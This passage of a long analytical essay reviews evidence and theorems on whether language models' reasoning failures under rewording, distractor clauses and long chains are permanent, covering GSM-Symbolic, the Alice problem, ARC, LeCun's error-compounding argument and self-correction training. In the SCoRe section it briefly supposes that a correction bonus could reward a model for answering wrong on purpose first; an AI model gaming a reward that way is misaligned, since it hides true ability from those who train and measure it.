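Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically. The middle column only weakly supports that conclusion. Most models scored slightly lower on the new versions, but GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose.

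Some of the drop may also be noise. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, treated each answer as a weighted coin toss with probability p of being correct, so the number of correct answers out of N has a variance of N × p × (1 − p). A model with a true success rate of 80% would then score anywhere from about 72 to 88 on 100 questions, and most of the reported differences are smaller than that.

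Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new questions were harder. The original question behind the Apple paper's example template has 62 toys in total, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce that question. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with more realistic ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole 5.9-point drop on the test, although the same calculation for Llama3-8b gave a difference of less than one point.

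Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that reasoning should not be modeled as a coin toss. They argued that a person should either solve a school problem every time or fail it every time, depending on whether they understand it, whatever names it uses. When they tested Gemma2-9b on questions with only the names changed, it sometimes failed questions it had solved in their original form. They also found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma's answers were correct on the original test and 98.3% on the new one. Over four steps, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but Gemma's score fell by eight. They conceded that their results are not statistically significant under the other side's assumptions.

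In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later reran 20 of the open models. After accounting for some questions being harder than others, they found a significant change in accuracy for only eight models. For five of those eight, the effect disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the significant cases. The reanalysis may have missed real effects, particularly with only 100 original questions, and the changes mostly went in the same direction. But the models with a clear drop were small ones that few people would now choose for arithmetic.

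All of this concerns average accuracy, while Chollet's claim is about the worst case. The reply about changed names is closer to his claim than the headline result, but it shows only that a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024 fails this way on some questions.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one of the original problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The question is how many he has, and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

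The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b correctly calculated Sunday's total as 88, but then subtracted the five small kiwis to get 83 and answered 44 + 58 + 83 = 185. Llama3-8b wrote the subtraction as if the problem had asked for it, and o1-mini wrote that it was needed.

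o1-preview made a similar mistake with a shopping list. The problem gave today's prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but the model took off 10% and answered $261.90. Examples did not help much. Llama3-8b did no better on the altered questions after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

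Some clauses in the test were less clearly irrelevant. Another problem was to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, since the donation doesn't change the prices. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason.

The 2026 rerun *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* examined this problem. Apple had not released the altered questions, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, which gave 945 usable questions. It then used GPT-5.5 to remove any clause that a reasonable solver might take into account, which left 117 questions. On the unfiltered set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper. On the filtered set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost zero to two points, which is within the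 margin of error.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the rerun used the version that was current when the Apple paper came out. Its recovery must therefore come from the choice of clauses, not from two years of progress. This suggests that a good part of the original drop came from ambiguous questions.

However, the filter may have been too generous to the models. A model inclined to subtract small kiwis may also judge the remark about their size ambiguous, and so remove exactly the questions that fool models but not people. The rerun itself suggests that a remark about unusually small apricots is a reasonable cue to leave them out of the count, which most people would dispute. A second filter, run with Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was again indistinguishable from zero. That helps, but both judges were language models, so someone would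 have to give the same questions to people to settle the matter. The test also had 117 questions, which is enough to rule out a fall of 30 points but not one of three or four.

### Alice's brother

The "Alice in Wonderland" problem is shorter and less open to such objections. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of work first released in 2024. It compared four versions of the problem, with both numbers at seven or below and at least 30 attempts at each version.

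On average across the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4, for example, was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, although only the numbers had changed. A vote among repeated attempts would not have helped with the bad versions, because the most common answer was wrong.

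The numbers were too small for arithmetic to be the cause. Ambiguity about half-siblings can't explain the pattern either, because it would affect every version equally. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is again M + 1, and models that had failed the question about the brother's sisters did well on this one with every set of numbers. So they could read the text, do the sum and count Alice as a girl.

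The study also tested Chollet's second prediction, about patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved almost every version of it, including one with Bob in place of Alice. Its accuracy collapsed on an unpublished variant with both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. It also scored almost perfectly on the original and the Bob version, and poorly on the variant with both. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's training included the problem, but the experiment shows that a narrow patch of the kind Chollet described would produce this pattern.

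Reasoning models did better, though unevenly. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its scores varied widely with the numbers used. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 73% on the AIME 2024 competition but 0.3% on the friends problem. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three such problems, and their scores varied only a little with the numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that leaked questions could explain this, since OpenAI does not disclose its training data. That is possible, but the same objection applies to any success by a closed model, and ruling it out requires variants written after the model's release.

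Nezhurina and colleagues say their study's main limitation is the lack of variety in its problems. They give strong evidence that small changes to some easy questions could make models up to early 2025 answer wrongly, but they don't show that this is true of every question. They also judge that the Apple study offers no conclusive evidence of failure in strong models such as GPT-4o, so the researchers whose work supports Chollet's view don't all accept one another's evidence.

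### What Chollet has said since

Chollet's test of adaptation is a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% within a year would change his mind. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach that score, and said his answer would depend on the method. Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76%, and about 87% with more test-time compute.

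Chollet accepted that this was a real change. In a January 2025 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that passing the first version of ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" and something other than "pure memorized skill", but shows little about how intelligent a system is. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a similar position later in 2025. He thought that larger models alone were not the answer, but that systems that adapt while they work on a problem had made real progress. At that time, o3 still scored only 1–2% on the second version of ARC.

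This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because his theory already allowed for an exception. In a statement reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he said that models cannot adapt to novelty unless someone runs them inside a search loop or adds "active inference", his term for adjusting a model to a problem while the model works on it. A reasoning model that tries several approaches before it answers arguably falls under that exception. The keynote's claim about rewording, however, applied to any language model without exception.

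It is unclear whether he still believes that some rewording will always break a model. In March 2026, when he launched a third version of ARC, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* described his concern as models' limited ability to deal with novel situations. That is different from claiming that a new phrasing will break an answer the model already gets right. But his concession weakens the argument for the rewording claim, because he had inferred it from the premise that models only fetch stored programs, and he no longer believes that premise about every system built on a language model.

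### Making the claim testable

The universal claim is that for every model and every question it answers, some rewording of the question will make the model fail. Refuting it would require showing that a model answers every rewording of at least one question. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^235 different sequences of 50 tokens. Even if only one in 10^200 of them were a fair rewording of a given question, 10^35 would remain, which is too many to test. Tests cannot prove the claim either, because it covers every question and models that nobody has built yet, so a proof would have to be mathematical.

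A useful version of the claim must also specify how far accuracy has to fall. Otherwise a single random error would count as breaking the model, and the claim would be true even if the prompt were never reworded.

If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen rewordings without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand. That is enough for many practical purposes, but some rewording could still break the model, so a fair test of Chollet's idea needs a deliberate search for one, with a stated limit on the search effort.

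Such a test might start from questions that a model gets right in at least 19 of 20 attempts. It would allow only rewordings that a group of people answer as reliably as the original, and count a question as broken if the model's accuracy on some rewording falls below half. A search program would get, say, 1,000 tries per question to find one. Sceptics would predict that the search succeeds on most questions, and that its success rate does not fall from one generation of models to the next. The thresholds are arbitrary, but both sides could agree on them beforehand.

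Sceptics have already made roughly this kind of claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a true reasoner who solves a problem will solve every renamed copy. Nezhurina and colleagues expect a model that generalises well to show at most slight differences between versions. Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which they adapted to tasks new to them, and his account of patching implies that progress on old phrasings should not carry over to fresh ones. That account would be wrong if searches of the same size, using rewordings written after each model's training, broke fewer and fewer questions from one model to the next, even if every question still had one phrasing among the 10^35 that made the model fail. Such a rare failure would be weak evidence that a model is only matching patterns, which is what Chollet wanted the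 rewordings to show.

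## Mathematical arguments that the weakness is permanent

Only a proof could establish that these weaknesses are permanent, and researchers have published several results that look like proofs of this. A theorem applies to language models only if they meet its assumptions, and most of the problems with these arguments are in the assumptions rather than the algebra.

### Errors that add up

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded Meta's AI research laboratory. Each token a model writes has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If the errors are independent and none is later corrected, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

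If e is 1%, this number halves about every 69 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. If e is 0.1%, the number still halves about every 690 tokens. In a 2023 thread, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thinks a solution would require models that no longer produce each token from the ones before it.

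LeCun acknowledged one weak point in a March 2024 interview, calling independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two more such assumptions: that e is the same at every position, and that the model never repairs an error.

The assumption about repair matters most. Suppose a chain of reasoning that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. If p is the chance of being on track now, the chance at the next step is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r. This stops changing when the losses, pe, equal the recoveries, (1 − p)r, which happens at p = r/(e + r). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%.

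| Chance of being on track when e = 1% | After 50 steps | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| r = 0.1% | 61% | 19% | 9% |
| r = 1% | 68% | 51% | 50% |
| r = 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

LeCun's argument therefore depends on the disputed question of whether models can correct themselves, so it isn't independent evidence that they can't. The same is true of a more recent formal version, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's output with a reference text and assumes that extra tokens never bring the two closer together. That assumption is reasonable when the output must match the reference throughout, but it doesn't fit cases where a model makes a mistake in its chain of thought, corrects it and ends with the right answer.

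The repair model is a simplification too. If a language model can't recover from 1% of its errors, the exponential decline returns, though with a half-life of roughly 7,000 steps. Language models may also be worse at repairing their own errors than errors from other sources, and measured rates of recovery from planted errors vary widely. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) traces this blind spot for their own errors to whether a disturbance in the model's internal state grows or shrinks from step to step. That can differ between models, so the theory gives no reason to think the blind spot is permanent.

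Errors are also spread unevenly, which slows the decline LeCun predicts but doesn't necessarily stop it from being exponential. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5–10% of tokens carry much risk, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. But if the risky tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the decline is still exponential. If only 9% of tokens carry a 1% risk of error, the half-life is about 770 tokens, compared with 69 if every token carries that risk. The decline flattens out only if the number of risky tokens eventually stops growing. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

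Dependence between errors can also raise the failure rate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks, errors accumulate faster than independence predicts once the output passes a certain length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for how this could happen. If each mistake left in the text makes later ones more likely, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate without earlier mistakes and c is the strength of their effect. With q at 1% and c at 2%, the rate reaches 2.6% by step 50. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

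LeCun's formula applies to a model that must write a long answer in one pass and can't revise it. Human mathematicians would also do badly under those conditions. In the same interview, LeCun accepted that language models can generate many candidate answers and select the best, but objected that this wastes a great deal of computation. That objection is about efficiency and doesn't show that the problem is impossible to solve.

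### A paradox about equivalent questions

LeCun also argued in the interview that training covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, so someone can always break a model with a prompt unlike any in its training data. This is close to Chollet's claim about rewording, and neither man offers a proof. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) does prove something that sounds similar.

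They say that an AI reasons consistently if it always answers and, whenever it gets one version of a question right, gets every equivalent version right too. Their everyday example is a pair of differently worded questions about whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. In the theorem, however, a question may describe a number by giving a computer program that calculates it to any required precision, and two descriptions are equivalent if their programs calculate the same number. For example, one program might print 1 every time, and another might print 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

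One of their problems is about a patient called Jen, who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments. The treatments deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and the task is to minimise the total time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, Jen needs the second treatment for two seconds. If the rates are exactly equal, every split takes the same time, so the problem has many correct answers.

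Part I of the paradox is that an AI can solve every problem in such a collection if each problem comes in only one form. The AI can memorise an answer to the one problem where the two rates are equal. For any other problem, it can run the two programs until their outputs show which rate is higher.

In Part II, the AI must accept every form and always answer, so it will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. A simplified version of the argument sets a₁ to 1/2 and describes a₂ by a program that contains a copy of the AI. The program runs the copy on this same question and gives 1/2 as its estimate of a₂ until the copy answers. It then changes a₂ by too little to contradict its earlier estimates, making the second treatment faster if the AI gave most of the time to the first, and slower otherwise. After this small change, the correct solution is to use only the treatment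 that the AI neglected.

Part III shows that checking an answer can be harder than finding one, the reverse of the usual rule. Suppose the AI recommends the second treatment, and a reliable source reveals that using only the first is correct. Anyone can now solve the problem by copying the source. But the AI's answer is also correct if the rates are exactly equal, so a checker would have to decide whether two numbers are equal or differ by a tiny amount. No program can do that for every pair of descriptions of numbers.

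Randomness doesn't help. If a randomised checker were right more than half the time on every input, one could turn it into an ordinary program that was always right, and no such program exists. This result concerns only the checker's worst input, so Bastounis and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that an AI must either be certain of its answer or be no surer than a coin toss. A checker could correctly judge 99.99% of the answers people give it, even if it did no better than chance on a question that nobody asks.

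According to Part IV, the AI will get at least one question right without being able to prove its answer, because no proof exists in standard mathematics. Part V describes a way to avoid this problem. The AI compares the two programs' outputs until a time limit expires. If it finds a difference, it gives the answer and a proof; otherwise, it replies "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem that has a single answer. It needs the time limit because no program can identify in advance all the questions on which it should give up.

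These results have little to do with renamed characters or reordered clauses. No computer can always recognise that two programs calculate the same number, and people would find an obscure program harder to read than "1/2". Bastounis and colleagues reply that a solver may not need to identify the number. If the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times some number a, the answer is zero whatever a is. So answering can be easier than recognising equivalence, but the questions the AI is sure to fail still don't involve what this debate calls small changes.

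These questions are also very long, because each one contains the AI's own program. Bastounis and colleagues show that, if the program is written in MATLAB, the AI will fail on a question at most about 3,300 characters longer than the program. A language model's program includes its learned parameters, so with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, the question would take up about 200 gigabytes. A million tokens of text take up only about four megabytes. For any fixed maximum length, the number of possible questions is also finite, so a large enough table could contain the right answer to every one.

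Bastounis and colleagues reply that a human-level AI can't limit the length of the questions it accepts, because a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a number of any length. They also expect much shorter questions to cause failures, since a question needs to contain only the code that handles arithmetic. That may be true of conventional software, but a neural network has no obvious arithmetic section to copy out. They show that ChatGPT and Gemini each solved one problem like Jen's and failed another, but the theorem doesn't predict failure on questions that short.

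The theorem covers every computer program, including any design that might replace language models. It is also weaker than Chollet's claim that every question has a rewording that makes the model fail, because it shows only that some collections of problems include ones the model gets wrong.

### Abstention as a way out

Current models can say that they don't know, but this isn't what Part V requires. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes the theorem's function from practical methods, such as declining whenever the model's estimated confidence is below a threshold. These methods don't guarantee that the remaining answers are correct. Ravikumar also accepts that the theorem doesn't apply directly to present models, since nobody has shown that they treat equivalent questions consistently.

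In Ravikumar's view, the practical problem is that the usual tests reward guessing. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, and declining earns nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Ravikumar cites an index with a one-point penalty on which only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a study of 20 datasets in which reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining.

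A better scoring rule would help only if models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. If a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, a confidence threshold won't help, because the model will withhold right and wrong answers alike. Declining to answer therefore requires some of the self-checking ability that the sceptics doubt, but less than correcting an answer does, because the model can suspect an error without having to find it.

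### How an edit affects a chain of thought

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a change closer to an ordinary edit. It represents a question as a list of numbers, x, and the model's internal state after step k as another list, hₖ. Each step computes a new state from the previous state and the question, so hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x).

They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how much a change in the inputs can change the output. If two states differ by Δh and two questions by Δx, the next states differ by at most γΔh + CΔx, where γ and C are constants. They also assume that γ is less than 1, so each step shrinks the difference carried over from the previous state.

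For example, suppose γ is 0.5, C is 1, and an edit changes the question by one unit. After the first step, the states differ by at most 1. The second step halves that difference but uses the altered question again, which can add as much as 1 more, so the maximum becomes 1.5. It is 1.75 after the third step and approaches 2 as the chain gets longer. In general, the maximum approaches C/(1 − γ) times the size of the edit. It never falls to zero, however long the chain is, because the altered question enters at every step.

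Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning dampens the effect of an edit but never removes it. The dampening doesn't follow from their formula. Their bound falls as the chain gets longer only if the first step's sensitivity to the edit is greater than C/(1 − γ). But they start every chain from the same blank state, which limits this sensitivity to at most C. The bound therefore rises towards its ceiling, as it does in the example. Their experiments are better evidence. Answers generally varied less when the models took more steps, and the variation levelled off within the 16 steps they tested.

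A nonzero bound doesn't mean the answer changes, because the bound is a maximum and the real effect may be much smaller. The internal state can also shift without changing the answer. If an edit lowers the probability of the right option from 90% to 88%, that option is still the most probable. Wang and colleagues account for this with a margin R, the largest shift that leaves the final answer the same. No edit smaller than R(1 − γ)/C can change the answer, however long the chain. If R is 1 in the example, every edit smaller than half a unit leaves the answer unchanged.

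The theorem therefore guarantees that sufficiently small edits do no damage, which is nearly the opposite of proving that some small change always will. Wang and colleagues' example of an edit too large to tolerate turns an arithmetic question into a coding problem, so the answer ought to change.

This guarantee doesn't fully cover real models. A model writes its reasoning as separate tokens, so a tiny shift in probabilities can change which token it picks and, as a result, the rest of its reasoning. An edit that seems trivial to a person may also be a large change in the model's numerical representation of the text.

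Experiments are therefore needed to show whether models become less sensitive. Wang and colleagues gave four models the same questions with different instructions and scored how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning the same answer every time. The questions came from MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model | Accuracy on MATH | Variation on MATH | Variation on MMLU-Pro | Variation on GPQA |
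|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 0.622 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 0.350 | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 64.8% | 0.158 | 0.292 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 77.2% | 0.097 | 0.162 | 0.214 |

All four models are about the same size, so size can't explain the improvement. Better training and longer reasoning are more likely causes, but four models are too few to separate their effects.

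### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

An AI that abstains when in doubt can avoid errors, but it will leave some questions unanswered that people can answer. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. A human-level system has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

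Their proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematics and computation. Let A be an AI that judges whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

An accurate A can't declare that G stops, because the declaration would make itself false. It must give some other reply, and so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A itself can never give that answer. The proof needs trust as well as accuracy. People who thought that A might make a mistake could not rule out that it would wrongly approve G and set it running forever. (This short version assumes that A always finishes, and the full proof removes that assumption.)

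Panigrahy and Sharan also rule out several ways around the result. Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but someone could then write a similar program based on the new version. Asking only whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps, T, doesn't help either. A short proof shows that a certain program will not stop within T steps, but an accurate system must run for nearly T steps to give that answer.

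Allowing approximate answers isn't enough either. Suppose the system always finishes and only has to estimate the probability that a program stops, to within 25 percentage points. There is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system must always abstain. The theorem also extends to planning, Kambhampati's main test case, although the planning problems it uses represent the steps of a computer program and don't resemble block-stacking problems.

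The theorem applies to language models, as it does to every other kind of AI, but it uses very strict definitions of accuracy and human-level reasoning. A system that made one mistake in a billion answers would not count as accurate, and a system that failed on a single program like G would not count as having human-level reasoning. People have the same limitation. If G depended on a particular mathematician's verdict, that mathematician could never correctly announce that G stops, though colleagues who trusted the mathematician could.

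Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that programs that call on an AI's own judgement may become more common as these systems grow more general. Even then, the theorem would have no bearing on how often a model can find a mistake in algebra, where the correct verdict doesn't depend on the model's output.

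### What a detector can learn from

The last argument is about the examples a checker learns from. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats each possible world as a set of true statements. A detector is given the possible sets but not which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and it can find out whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each example, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

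A standard example from learning theory shows why true statements alone may not be enough for a detector to tell whether a model is truthful. Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the model produces every whole number. The detector receives true statements as examples, starting with 1, 2, 3. If there is no limit, it must eventually classify the model as truthful. Suppose it does so after the number 50. If the limit is 50, the later examples will only repeat earlier numbers, and the detector must eventually reverse its verdict. The next example could then be 51. Someone choosing the examples can keep the detector switching between the two verdicts forever.

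Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed only when a learner could work out the true set from the same examples, and earlier research had shown that few collections of sets allow this. Some do, however. If the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right one. (Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an impossible case.)

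If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every list of possible worlds. It checks whether the model would produce each labelled falsehood, and any falsehood the model produces will eventually appear with its label. In the example, a label marking 51 as false would be enough for the detector to decide.

Language models do learn from labelled errors. Their training text includes corrections and refutations, and developers can add more, as Shao and colleagues did with their graded proofs. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to them. If anything, it supports the view that self-checking depends on the right training.

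The positive result has little practical value, though. It sets no limit on how long the detector takes, and finding no falsehood so far never proves that none will appear. The detector also determines only whether a model ever produces a falsehood, which every current model obviously does, while users need to know whether a particular answer is false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can still succeed when some labels are wrong.

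## The case that scale and training will shrink the failures

If a checker has to learn from labelled errors, the models of 2023 failed at checking because nobody had trained them to do it. Optimists mainly argue that self-checking is a skill developers had not yet taught, and they expect errors in general to become rarer as training improves and models get more computation.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, gave a broad version of this view in a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule applied at vast scale produces complex results. He said that models had solved Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that he saw no sign that the benefits of more data and computing power were running out. But Brown was talking about what models can do at their best, and a model can learn to solve harder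 problems without becoming reliable on easy ones.

Yann Dubois co-leads an OpenAI team that works on the last stage of training. In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said that a model working on its own has some chance of making a mistake every couple of minutes, so longer jobs are more likely to end badly. This is close to LeCun's formula, and Dubois calls the problem inherent. But LeCun concludes that the field needs a different kind of model, while Dubois's team tries to lower the chance of error at each step. Dubois thinks that around December 2025 models became reliable enough for OpenAI's staff to trust them with a significant portion of their work.

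Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel in May 2025 that reinforcement learning could now produce "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop". He added that this had been conclusively shown only in mathematics and competitive programming.

### Why the skill was missing

One reason models may not learn to check their work from human writing is that people usually publish their solutions without the wrong turns. DeepSeek's researchers make this point in *DeepSeek-R1* to explain why they skipped the usual stage of training a model to imitate worked answers. Such answers often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at continuing after a mistake.

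*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers evidence that models had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it. It compares how models respond to an error in their own partial answer and to the same error presented as someone else's. On school arithmetic problems, they reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was presented as someone else's, but only about 18% when it was in their own text. Adding the word "But" after their own error raised the 18% to 61%. Since adding one word can't teach a model arithmetic, the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

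The word "Wait" also strongly hints that something is wrong. Every text in this comparison contained an error, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers the same hint would spoil. However, reasoning models often produce the word themselves. One of them, QwQ-32B, began with "Wait" more often than with any other word, in between 38% and 77% of its continuations, depending on the test.

### An early attempt to train self-correction

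Showing a model examples of self-correction was not enough to teach it the skill well. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition problems from MATH. Before the model had any training in self-correction, asking it to review its answers lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points. After the researchers trained it on pairs of wrong and corrected answers, review raised its accuracy by only 1.8 points.

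They found two causes. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. It had also learned to write the best first answer it could and then barely change it. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same habit, because on the training problems a model gets the same reward for answering correctly at first as for correcting its answer later.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are still typical mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, giving two right answers scores 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. The bonus could encourage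 a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, but first-attempt accuracy rose during training, so this can't have happened much.

| Share of all MATH problems | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained on example corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

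SCoRe turned a loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model still corrected only about one in seven of its mistakes. The method worked better for programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which then corrected about a third of its faulty programs on problems it had not trained on.

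Kumar and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for single answers. Its first-attempt accuracy rose to 61.8%, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the model was asked to review its answers. In this case, rewarding correct answers did not teach the model to review them.

### How rewarding answers produces backtracking

DeepSeek also rewarded only the final answer and its format, but its model could write thousands of tokens before answering, so it could correct a mistake before the training software scored the attempt.

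Suppose the model makes an algebra slip in 8 of its 16 attempts at a problem. In two of those eight, it happens to write "wait", redoes the step and gets the right answer, so ten attempts are right and six are wrong. DeepSeek's formula gives each right attempt a weight of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.3.

Because the weight applies to every token in the attempt, training makes the model more likely to write "wait" and redo the step after a slip of this kind, and less likely to carry on without correcting it. The slip itself also becomes less likely, because the two corrected attempts reinforce it with a combined weight of about +1.5, while the six uncorrected ones discourage it with a combined weight of −7.7. Both changes happen without anyone marking where the mistake was.

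DeepSeek repeated this process for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the answers. The process also gives a positive weight to any needless recheck in an attempt that was right all along. This may be one reason DeepSeek still saw the model overthink simple questions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such reflection as arising spontaneously during training. It is spontaneous in that nobody programmed it, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. DeepSeek had already trained its starting model on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned to reflect from that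 data.

Patel raised a related objection with Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken. He cited a study from Tsinghua University in which a model without the reasoning training, given enough attempts, solved problems as well as the reasoning model did. He suggested that the training might add no new ability and only make good answers more frequent. Bricken replied that making good answers more frequent is what reliability requires. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but someone who asks once will usually get a wrong answer. Training that raises the success rate to 90% makes the model far more useful, even though it adds no new ability.

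Douglas also doubted that the finding would hold for larger training runs. He pointed out that DeepMind's chess and Go programs had learned from rewards alone to play better than any human. The rules of those games always determine who won, though, and most questions have no comparable way to check an answer.

### Recovering from planted errors

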